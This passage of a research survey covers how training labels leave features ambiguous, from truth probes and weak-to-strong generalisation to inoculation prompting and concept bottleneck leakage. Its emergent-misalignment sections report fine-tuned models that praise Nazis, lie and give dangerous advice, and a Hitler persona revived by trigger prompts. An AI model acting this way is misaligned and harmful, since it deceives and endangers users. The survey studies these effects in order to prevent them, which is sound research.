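The layer that a probe reads also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above nearly all true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. The early probes may have learned something like "these words belong together". That feature gives the right label for "Paris is in France" and the wrong one for "Paris is not in France", so a training set without negations can't separate it from truth.

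*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic answers did not work on those five types, and probes trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored an AUC of 0.28 on them, well below chance. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one. The model therefore has a direction that separates true from false in all these cases, but training on labels from one kind of case doesn't reliably find it. The mixed training set included the examples needed to distinguish that direction from others.

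The same paper found that probes transferred between sycophancy and the other types much better in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in the chatbots built from them. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore fail after further training.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Other researchers have tested the same kind of generalisation by training the whole model. For their 2023 paper *Generalization Analogies*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues built a set of tests known as GENIES. They trained reward models on one kind of example and tested them on another, using 69 such shifts in eight categories, and made the 15 hardest into a benchmark. The reward models were meant to score responses by whether they followed the instruction. They didn't learn to do this by default, and instead gave higher scores to responses that resembled the voices found in internet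 text. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behaviour, much as the later probes failed to distinguish truth from features that accompany it.

Peter Hase and colleagues reported more encouraging results in their 2024 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They sorted questions ranging from third-grade science to university-level subjects by seven measures of difficulty, then trained language models on the easy ones and tested them on the hard ones. They calculated the gain from easy training data as a share of the gain from hard training data. For example, if a model scores 50 per cent on hard questions without this training, 68 per cent after training on easy ones and 70 per cent after training on hard ones, the share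 is 18/20, or 90 per cent. In their experiments it was usually between 70 and 100 per cent.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also from 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied labels that contain mistakes. They used a small language model in place of the human judge and trained a much more capable model on its answers. They then measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the score the large model would reach with correct labels was recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60 per cent, and the large one scores 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels but would have scored 90 per cent with correct ones, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own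 confident answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. When the task was to predict which chatbot response people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap.

On an optimistic reading, a pretrained model already has a concept of a correct answer, and labels for easy cases only have to select it. The weak-to-strong results support this most directly, because the large model often gave the right answer where its labels were wrong. It had learned something other than to predict what the labeller would say, although that rule fitted the labels best.

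However, the researchers could run these tests only because they knew the answers. Success on university questions shows that a model has gone beyond a third-grade labeller, but not whether it has learned to report what is true or what a well-informed person would say, since the two agree on every question in the test. A model that simulates a careful expert would pass, just as one that simulates the thorough observer would fit ARC's improved training set.

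The weak-to-strong paper names two further differences between its experiments and training a model on questions beyond human knowledge. Its large models had probably read people's correct answers to similar questions during pretraining, whereas nobody has written answers to questions beyond human knowledge. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors, because their training text is full of human judgements. For both reasons, the published results may be better than results on questions beyond human knowledge would be, though nobody knows by how much.

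### Modelling what the judge believes

If a learner's best rule will include a model of the judge anyway, a trainer could make that model explicit and use it to correct the labels. Lang and Forré (2025) develop the mathematics for this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand. Some people gave high ratings because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. With a model of what those people believed, a learner can infer that they value grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

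Each behaviour has features of various strengths, and the person attaches a value R to each feature. The true worth of a behaviour is the sum of true strength × R over all the features. The person's score is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the person believes the features have. Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows both the true and the believed strengths and has to work out R from the scores.

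Their example is a reviewer who rates computer code. The strengths in the table follow that example, and the scores are invented for a reviewer who values a vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −3, simplicity at 1 and validity at 2.

| Code | What the reviewer sees | What the code contains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | syntax error 1, validity 1 | the same | −1 |
| B | simplicity 1, validity 1 | the same | 3 |
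| C | syntax error 3, validity 2 | the same | −5 |
| D | validity 1 | vulnerability 1, validity 1 | 2 |

A learner that assumes D's score reflects the vulnerability first uses A, B and C to find the right values for syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Because D is valid code with a vulnerability and scores 2, the learner then estimates that the reviewer values a vulnerability at 0. A learner that accounts for what the reviewer saw avoids this mistake, but it can't find the right value either. The reviewer never noticed a vulnerability, so −5, 0 and +5 all fit the scores equally well.

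If we add a fifth piece of code, E, in which the reviewer notices a vulnerability and gives a score of −3, the learner with the belief model solves V + 2 = −3 and gets V = −5, even though the reviewer missed the vulnerability in D. Without the belief model, D and E look identical but have scores of 2 and −3, so the best compromise is V = −2.5.

Lang and Forré prove a general version, in which feedback determines the true worth of every behaviour if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person believed they saw. The learner can use a broader model of the person's beliefs than the true one, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building this broader model from a large pretrained model, but the proposal is preliminary and the work is theoretical.

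The approach makes good use of a judge's mistakes, but it assumes much of what ARC's reporter was supposed to provide. The learner needs a representation of what the reviewer believed to interpret the score for D, and a representation of the actual vulnerability to penalise similar code later. A pretrained model may well have both, but the trainer still has to find them among the model's internal features and tell them apart.

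## Naming the feature in words, in a prompt or during fine-tuning

The simplest way to pick out one of a language model's features is to name it. A user can put an instruction and a few labelled examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The instruction specifies the feature, and an experimenter can include or omit it while keeping the examples the same.

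### An instruction with the category withheld

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of this kind, AmbiBench. Each sentence in it has two features, and either could determine whether the right answer is the letter X or Y. In some sentences the features are the subject (a person or an animal) and the place (indoors or outdoors). In others they are the gender of a pronoun and whether a religious leader is mentioned, or whether there is a proper noun and whether there is a negation.

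One prompt tells the reader to output X if the sentence mentions a human and Y otherwise. Two labelled sentences follow, and then a third without a label:

| Sentence | Subject | Place | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse is in the woodlands | animal | outdoors | Y |
| A student is in the laboratory | human | indoors | X |
| A mountain lion is in the film studio | animal | indoors | Y by subject, X by place |

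In the other version of the prompt, the words "category withheld" replace the name of the feature. The two labels then fit either feature, so nobody can work out the third label.

When the feature was not named, people and many of the models were right about half the time. Once it was named, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. Two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did almost as well. The base version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did much worse, and so did smaller models with feedback training, so neither size nor feedback training was enough on its own.

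People also scored 100 per cent on negation when the instruction didn't name it, so they apparently expected negation to be the feature that mattered. The two features always give different answers for the third sentence, so people who expected negation would answer wrongly whenever the hidden feature was the proper noun. But only 84 people took this part of the test, with one prompt each, or about seven people for each combination of feature and instruction type.

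### Twenty examples instead of a name

In a second experiment, the instruction never named the feature. People and models labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the right answer after each. The first answer shows only which letter goes with that sentence's features. Each later sentence has an even chance of ruling out one of the two candidate features, so the probability that the labels still fit both after k sentences is 1/2^(k−1), or 1/16 after five and 1/512 after ten. Tamkin and his co-authors compared the people and models with an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the labels rule out one feature and then makes no mistakes. By this calculation, the ideal learner labels the sixth sentence correctly about 97 per cent of the time.

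The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants but worse than the ideal learner. The researchers warn against calling this superhuman, since people may lose concentration over 20 such sentences.

They then fine-tuned the base model on 272 ambiguous prompts covering four of the features and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to beat it over the first eight sentences. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied made no difference. A model can therefore learn from examples to work out which feature a trainer means, but only if the examples are ambiguous at first.

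A model could also use a feature without being able to name it. When asked at the end of a prompt what the withheld category was, the feedback-trained models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but did poorly on the other features.

The same ambiguity can go unnoticed in ordinary work. In another of their tests, a user wants commands that create storage space on Amazon's cloud service, and gives two examples. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names and place the storage in Japan. For a person without a Japanese name, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another, which it did far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin made the results nearly perfect.

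### Overcoming a strong preference

Networks trained from scratch tend to learn whichever feature is easiest to extract, but a language model also has preferences from its earlier training. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured these preferences in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave GPT-3 models 16 ambiguous examples, labelled 0 or 1, and tested them on 1,200 disambiguating ones.

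Both the base model and text-davinci-002 generally classified film and restaurant reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length or final punctuation mark. Neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion mentioned when classifying online comments. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to use shallow features, such as whether the sentences share words, while text-davinci-002 used the logical relationship.

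Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the other feature. They named it in an instruction, changed the labels from 0 and 1 to meaningful words such as "short" and "long", or replaced half of the examples with disambiguating ones. The table gives the share of text-davinci-002's answers that matched the intended feature when the logical relationship was the alternative.

| Intended feature | No help | Label words | Instruction | Disambiguating examples |
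|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Government text or telephone call | 39.5% | 97.7% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
| Contains a negation | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Length | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Shared words | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

Naming the feature worked very well for the kind of text and badly for length and shared words. The model had surely seen the words "short" and "long" many times in training, so a more likely explanation is that comparing the lengths of two sentences is hard for it, whereas the word "fiction" is close in meaning to the sentences it describes. The disambiguating examples were also unreliable, even though eight of the 16 examples contradicted the logical relationship and an ideal learner choosing between two features would need only one such example.

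On average across all the tasks, an instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of the less favoured feature from 30.5 to 54.7 per cent but slightly lowered the base model's. Adding a stock explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark", raised text-davinci-002's figure the most, to 64.3 per cent. The same model did better on AmbiBench, probably because the features there all concerned the meaning of short, simple sentences and the model had no strong preference to overcome.

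### Do newer models still do this?

Much newer models also do worse when examples are ambiguous. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters, either ambiguous examples or ones that identified the rule. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples on both tasks, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. The comparison doesn't measure which feature the models favour when the examples are ambiguous.

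Experiments with small models show that it can be hard to give a familiar label word a new meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models with examples in which good reviews were labelled negative and bad ones positive. A model that had learned the swap would always have given the swapped label, but the models did so for only 51.6 and 52.6 per cent of reviews in two collections, which is close to chance. The paper also reports that no answer was both correct and the same as the swapped label, but this is true by definition, because the swapped label is always the wrong one.

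Label words also affect which answers a model treats as allowed, and this can matter more than their meaning. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters. When every example had the same label, accuracy fell to 12 per cent or less, even if the label was a sensible word. When the labels were assorted nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability for the next answer.

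These three papers don't repeat the comparison by Si and his co-authors, and they don't test the leading commercial models of 2026. Current models' preferences could therefore be stronger or weaker than those measured in GPT-3.

### A narrow fault that spreads

Instructions in a prompt last only for the conversation, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The trainer supplies prompts with responses, and the model learns to produce those responses. The responses therefore serve as labels, and they can be just as ambiguous as other labels.

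In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws, without warning the user. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

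At least three rules fit the training responses:

| Request | "Write insecure code" | "Be harmful" | "Be harmful when the prompt looks like a coding task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | insecure code | insecure code | insecure code |
| Ordinary question | normal answer | harmful answer | normal answer |
| Ordinary question, answer to be formatted as code | normal answer | harmful answer | harmful answer |

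The original experiment had two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. The second control used the same insecure responses, but the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. This did not cause broad misalignment in the standard tests either. Since the responses were identical, the wording of the requests made the difference. When the user has asked for insecure code, the data also fits the rule "do what the user asks", which the model already followed.

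Dubiński and colleagues tried to remove the fault by adding ordinary helpful conversations to the training data. These conversations contradict "be harmful" but fit the third rule. After training on mixtures with up to 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) to put its answer in a Python template, the rate was 22.3 per cent for the mixture with 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent for the one with 90 per cent.

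They got a similar result with recipes. A fifth of the training recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. When the researchers used 10,000 helpful conversations to fine-tune a model already trained on insecure code, its misalignment rate with the template fell to 0.41 per cent. This was still about ten times the rate without the template.

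Researchers still disagree about why training so often arrives at the broad rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted one narrow data set just as well but spread less far. They found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Both findings suggest that the earlier training largely determines how the misalignment will spread, though the failed search doesn't prove that a narrower solution is out of reach.

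The measurements are also less reliable than they first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the data sets differed in response length, a familiar spurious feature in reward models. When the lengths were matched, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold on the same answers substantially changes the reported rate of misalignment.

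### Naming the unwanted trait

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests a general method, inoculation prompting. Two groups published it independently in 2025. The trainer has responses that combine something worth learning with something unwanted, and proceeds as follows:

1. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait.
2. Put it in front of every training example, leaving the responses as they are.
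3. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
4. Remove the instruction before using the model.

The clearest demonstration is in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which rewrote the answers to a set of school mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these answers, learned both traits and also showed them when answering general questions. Every training answer had both traits, so the responses contained no evidence that the trainer wanted only one.

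The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. Without that instruction at test time, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts instead included "You always capitalize your responses", the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation wasn't perfect in GPT-4.1, where the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The instruction didn't have this effect in a small Qwen model.

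The method also worked when the traits appeared in different examples. A model trained on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. A model trained with the instruction added to only the Spanish examples reliably answered in French.

When fine-tuning a model on insecure code, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The fine-tuned model still wrote insecure code, but the broad misalignment almost disappeared. The same prompt also reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers were harmless but had caused some misalignment without the prompt, so it is hard to explain emergent misalignment simply as harmful behaviour spreading from one subject to others.

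### Why asking for the trait helps

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.001 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The training loss for choosing Spanish is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 6.9 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. If the only choice is between Spanish and English, the first training step pushes the log odds of Spanish in proportion to 1 minus the probability, which is 0.999 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction therefore makes the push about 20 times weaker. The capitals are still surprising, so the pressure to learn them remains.

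The original data fit the rule "always use Spanish and capitals". Adding an instruction to use Spanish makes the data also fit "always use capitals, and use Spanish when told to". Both rules predict every response in the modified data, so the instruction doesn't rule out the first. But the second requires a smaller change to the model, which already uses Spanish when told to.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a way of choosing the instruction, in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In their account, the best instruction brings out the unwanted trait as strongly as possible before fine-tuning, and the wanted trait as little as possible. If it brought out the wanted trait as well, training would have little left to teach. They report that instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour beforehand left less of it after training, as the proposed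 mechanism predicts. A trainer can measure how strongly an instruction elicits the behaviour in the original model before doing any fine-tuning.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

If the model has learned a conditional rule, some prompts should still trigger it. Tan and colleagues noticed that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the training used different wording.

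Dubiński and colleagues studied this in more detail, using a data set of 90 innocuous questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions also demanded an unusual answer format. A model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked to answer in that format. The researchers also trained ten models with the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them showed little of the persona when tested without a system prompt, but gave the name Hitler nearly every time when the instruction was restored.

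The exact instruction is a request for an unexpected character, so it unsurprisingly works as a trigger. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90 per cent of answers for some models and none for others. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought it back too. When the inoculating instruction was instead about answering as a well-known person of the twentieth century, only prompts very close to the original had this effect. The researchers therefore treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

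The control that inspired the method has the same weakness in one model. After training on insecure code that had been requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the test question mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o did so 0.3 per cent of the time.

These experiments mostly used responses written by another model or person, whereas developers often train a model on its own responses. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its production models and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. To get closer to those conditions, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had generated under the inoculating instruction. Prompts similar or opposite in meaning to that instruction no longer caused misalignment. The exact instruction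 still caused it in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on answers from another model. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement in a similar test. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

One proposed repair is to train the model on the prompts that bring the trait back. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the instruction back into an inoculated model's prompts and trains the model to give the answers it gave without the instruction. These examples disambiguate the conditional rule, but they cover only the triggers that the trainer includes.

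### Words need a concept behind them

An instruction works as inoculation only if its meaning fits the trait. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction saying the model's code often has a subtle error prevented most of the emergent misalignment, while a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error did not. A meaningless string of characters didn't help either. Small differences in wording could also matter, since instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

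They also trained a model to associate names with behaviours. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on answers written in Spanish and in capitals. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish, but it had not done so before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, though the model had learned that association in the same way.

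The name "Bob" contains no information about Spanish, so it could separate the two traits only because earlier training had connected it with one of them. Ordinary words work the same way, through connections the model learned from its training text. An instruction therefore selects a concept the model already has, which adds information that the labels lack. It can't supply a missing concept, and the GPT-3 results on length and shared words suggest that it helps little when the model has trouble applying the concept. It also brings in whatever else the model associates with the words.

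*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) shows that inventing a new word doesn't avoid these associations. Its inoculating instructions used an artificial token whose name included the word "quarantine". The model then gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21 on questions like those in training and 0.17 on others. Prompts that mentioned a quarantine without using the token raised these rates to 0.51 and 0.37, and prompts about a sandbox or a simulation raised them less.

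The instruction is also part of the input, so its own features may correlate with the training responses. The meaning, grammatical form and words of "Adopt an unexpected character" always occur together during fine-tuning. The opposite instruction separates the words from the meaning by keeping most of the words and reversing the meaning. Models that still produced the persona under that instruction were responding at least partly to the words themselves.

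## Labelling features, reasons and criteria as well as outcomes

An instruction specifies a feature once for a whole conversation or training set. A trainer can also label each example with the properties that lead to the answer, the reason for a choice, or the criteria that a good answer meets. These labels are feature specifications, like the background labels in Waterbirds, but most of them identify what the model should use rather than ignore.

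### Wing colour first, species second

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained image networks to identify a bird's species in two steps. One part of the network, g, turns a photograph x into scores for attributes, called concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The other part, f, predicts the species from those scores alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). The layer of scores is a bottleneck because all the information f gets about the photograph passes through it.

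Each training example consists of a photograph, its attributes and its species. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the attributes from photographs, and f learns to predict the species from the true attributes.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise the species loss + λ × the sum of the attribute losses.

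With λ = 0, the joint method does not use the attribute labels and becomes ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more closely the scores have to match those labels.

The bird collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes/no attributes. A second experiment used 36,369 knee X-rays. Its ten attributes were radiologists' ratings of signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the network predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The severity errors in the table are root mean square errors, roughly the typical distance from the right grade.

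| Training | Species error | Severity error | Species error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 0.441 | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 | 48.2% |

The bottleneck cost some accuracy on birds and none on knees. On the X-rays, a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case to see when attribute labels save data. With k attributes, d input numbers, and noise of variance σ_C² in the attributes and σ_Y² in the final label, the bottleneck model's avoidable error, as a share of the ordinary model's, is at most

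((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

when there are many examples. With 10 attributes, 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.11/1.1, or a tenth. Attribute labels therefore help most when there are few of them and they are more reliable than the final label.

A user can also correct a bottleneck model by overwriting a score. If the model predicts a bone spur but the radiologist sees only a flaw in the image, she can set that score to zero and get a new severity prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the true ratings. Correcting two of the ten scores reduced the severity error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

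The last column of the table comes from a test like Waterbirds, but with a different kind of place for each species in the training images, so that all robins might appear against the sky. The researchers shuffled the places in the test images. The bottleneck models made fewer mistakes than the ordinary network, and Koh and colleagues' explanation is that species share attributes. Birds with red wings, for example, appear in many kinds of place, so red wings aren't tied to any one of them.

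The attribute labels didn't rule out using the background, though. The researchers gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a network could still predict red wings perfectly by memorising which places go with red-winged species. If there are 20 such species, the network has to memorise 20 kinds of place, while a red wing is a single visible property, so the labels did make the shortcut harder to learn. The bottleneck models still misidentified nearly half the birds. They also got about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent in the original photographs, although pasted images may also be harder to read. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of attributes would not necessarily make a model more robust.

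### Scores that carry more than their attribute

If f receives only a score for bone spurs, its only information should be whether the knee has bone spurs. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by jointly training knee models with a single attribute each and comparing each model with a predictor that received the radiologists' true rating for that attribute. Across the ten attributes, the predictors given true ratings had severity errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten attributes, so a single score carried most of the information the network had about the knee.

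Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it because g can lower the severity loss by encoding extra information in its scores. If the true rating is 2, scores of 1.9 and 2.1 both give a low attribute loss, but f can learn that 1.9 means mild arthritis and 2.1 means severe.

Leakage can also arise when g is trained without any information about the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones through two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both attributes were always false and gave no information about whether a digit was odd. They trained g on the attributes alone, and then trained f on g's scores. Even so, f was right 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

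The scores revealed the digits because they are continuous. For example, a nine might get a score of 0.02 for "is a 4" and a zero might get 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but f can use the difference to distinguish the nine from the zero. Independent training prevents this because it trains f only on the true attributes. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

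An incomplete list of attributes makes leakage worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label was positive when at least two of three independent numbers were above zero, but the attribute labels covered only two of the numbers. Those two true attributes determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two attribute scores must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing attribute didn't reliably help, because that unit sometimes encoded the labelled attributes instead.

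Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes much of the hidden information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent on tasks where the attributes were uninformative. But many rounded scores together can still hold a lot of information. Eight yes/no answers can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 cases, which is more than the number of bird species in the dataset. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no attributes captured more about the images than one might expect.

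### Repairing leakage, or allowing it

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by comparing how much an attribute's score reveals about the final label with how much the true attribute reveals. If the score reveals more, the excess is leakage. The paper applies the same comparison to what one attribute's score reveals about another attribute. These measures predicted more accurately than earlier ones how well models respond to corrections.

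They also explain why leakage matters to a user. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and one of its attributes is how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the attributes, so the aggressiveness score may also encode the model's prediction of spread. A doctor who corrects the score then unknowingly erases that prediction.

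*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the information the scores carry. On its test tasks, accuracy rose steadily as a user corrected more groups of attributes, while jointly trained models without the penalty became less accurate partway through the corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that removing all leakage makes a model useless when the list of attributes is incomplete, as it usually is. He gave bird models only 22 attributes. A leak-free model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled units alongside its 22 attribute scores identified 73.3 per cent and scored the attributes about as accurately.

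To keep the second model correctable, he added a loss that measures its errors when all 22 scores are replaced with their true values. This rewards the model for taking wing colour from the wing-colour score and using the extra units for everything else. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, compared with 2.0 without the added loss.

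In practice, users rarely check every attribute, and correcting only some of them can do harm. Suppose severity is the sum of two ratings with true values of 2 and 1, and the model predicts 1 and 2, so its total of 3 is correct. If a radiologist corrects only the first rating, the total rises to 4, and she has to correct the second to bring it back to 3. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm on average, even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. In their experiments, his added loss made it safer to correct all the attributes but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting a few. They add a second penalty for any correction that raises the error along the way, and report that the two together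 greatly reduce the harm without reducing accuracy.

The hidden information may also be wrong for unfamiliar images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes MixCEM, a model whose internal representations stay within their usual range on such images, so corrections still work.

### An attribute label is another label

These repairs control how a model uses its attribute scores, but not which feature of the photograph each score depends on. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the bird models and found that the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird. For leg colour, none of their three mapping methods highlighted the legs, even in the independently trained model, which they otherwise considered the best. They suspect that saliency maps may be a poor tool for these models, so the maps alone don't prove that the scores depended on the wrong parts of the photograph.

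The labels give a better reason to expect it, because all birds of a species share their attribute labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its leg colour. If only one species in the collection has orange legs, its head, its song perch and its silhouette may each predict the label "orange legs" perfectly. The ordinary photographs in the collection can't separate these features from leg colour, though a photograph edited to change the bird's legs could. The knee data leave less room for such shortcuts, because radiologists rated each X-ray separately and two patients with equally severe arthritis can have different ratings.

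An attribute label therefore has the same ambiguity as a species label, on a smaller scale. A person who reads "leg" knows where to look, but g receives only a 1 or a 0 in a numbered column. The changed-background test showed that labelling attributes still helps when they occur in many combinations, because a shortcut then has to account for all 112 columns at once.

### Asking people what mattered

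A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed also asking for the reasons behind the choice. In their main task, a person compares two mushrooms that differ in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. The person chooses a mushroom, says which one is better on each feature, and describes in words which features decided the choice.

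The reward model learns from both kinds of comparison through a combined loss,

(1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on single features,

with β = 0.5. Peng and colleagues then use the description to make new training examples. They assume that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant, so swapping its values between the two mushrooms should leave the choice unchanged. If a person prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) because of the first feature, the method adds the pair (0, 2) and (10, 1) with the same preference. With six features of which one mattered, a single answer can yield up to 2⁵ = 32 labelled pairs, counting the original.

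The swapped pairs are disambiguating examples. In the chatbot comparisons, the better response was always one unit more accurate and one unit longer, so any weights with a + b = 2 fitted. If the person says that only accuracy mattered, swapping the lengths gives a pair in which the better response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. To predict the same preference for this pair, the weights must satisfy a − b = 2. The two equations give a = 2 and b = 0, so length has no effect.

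In simulations, the full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to find the right reward, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also worked on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted each real description, such as a wish for "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops", into a list of relevant features.

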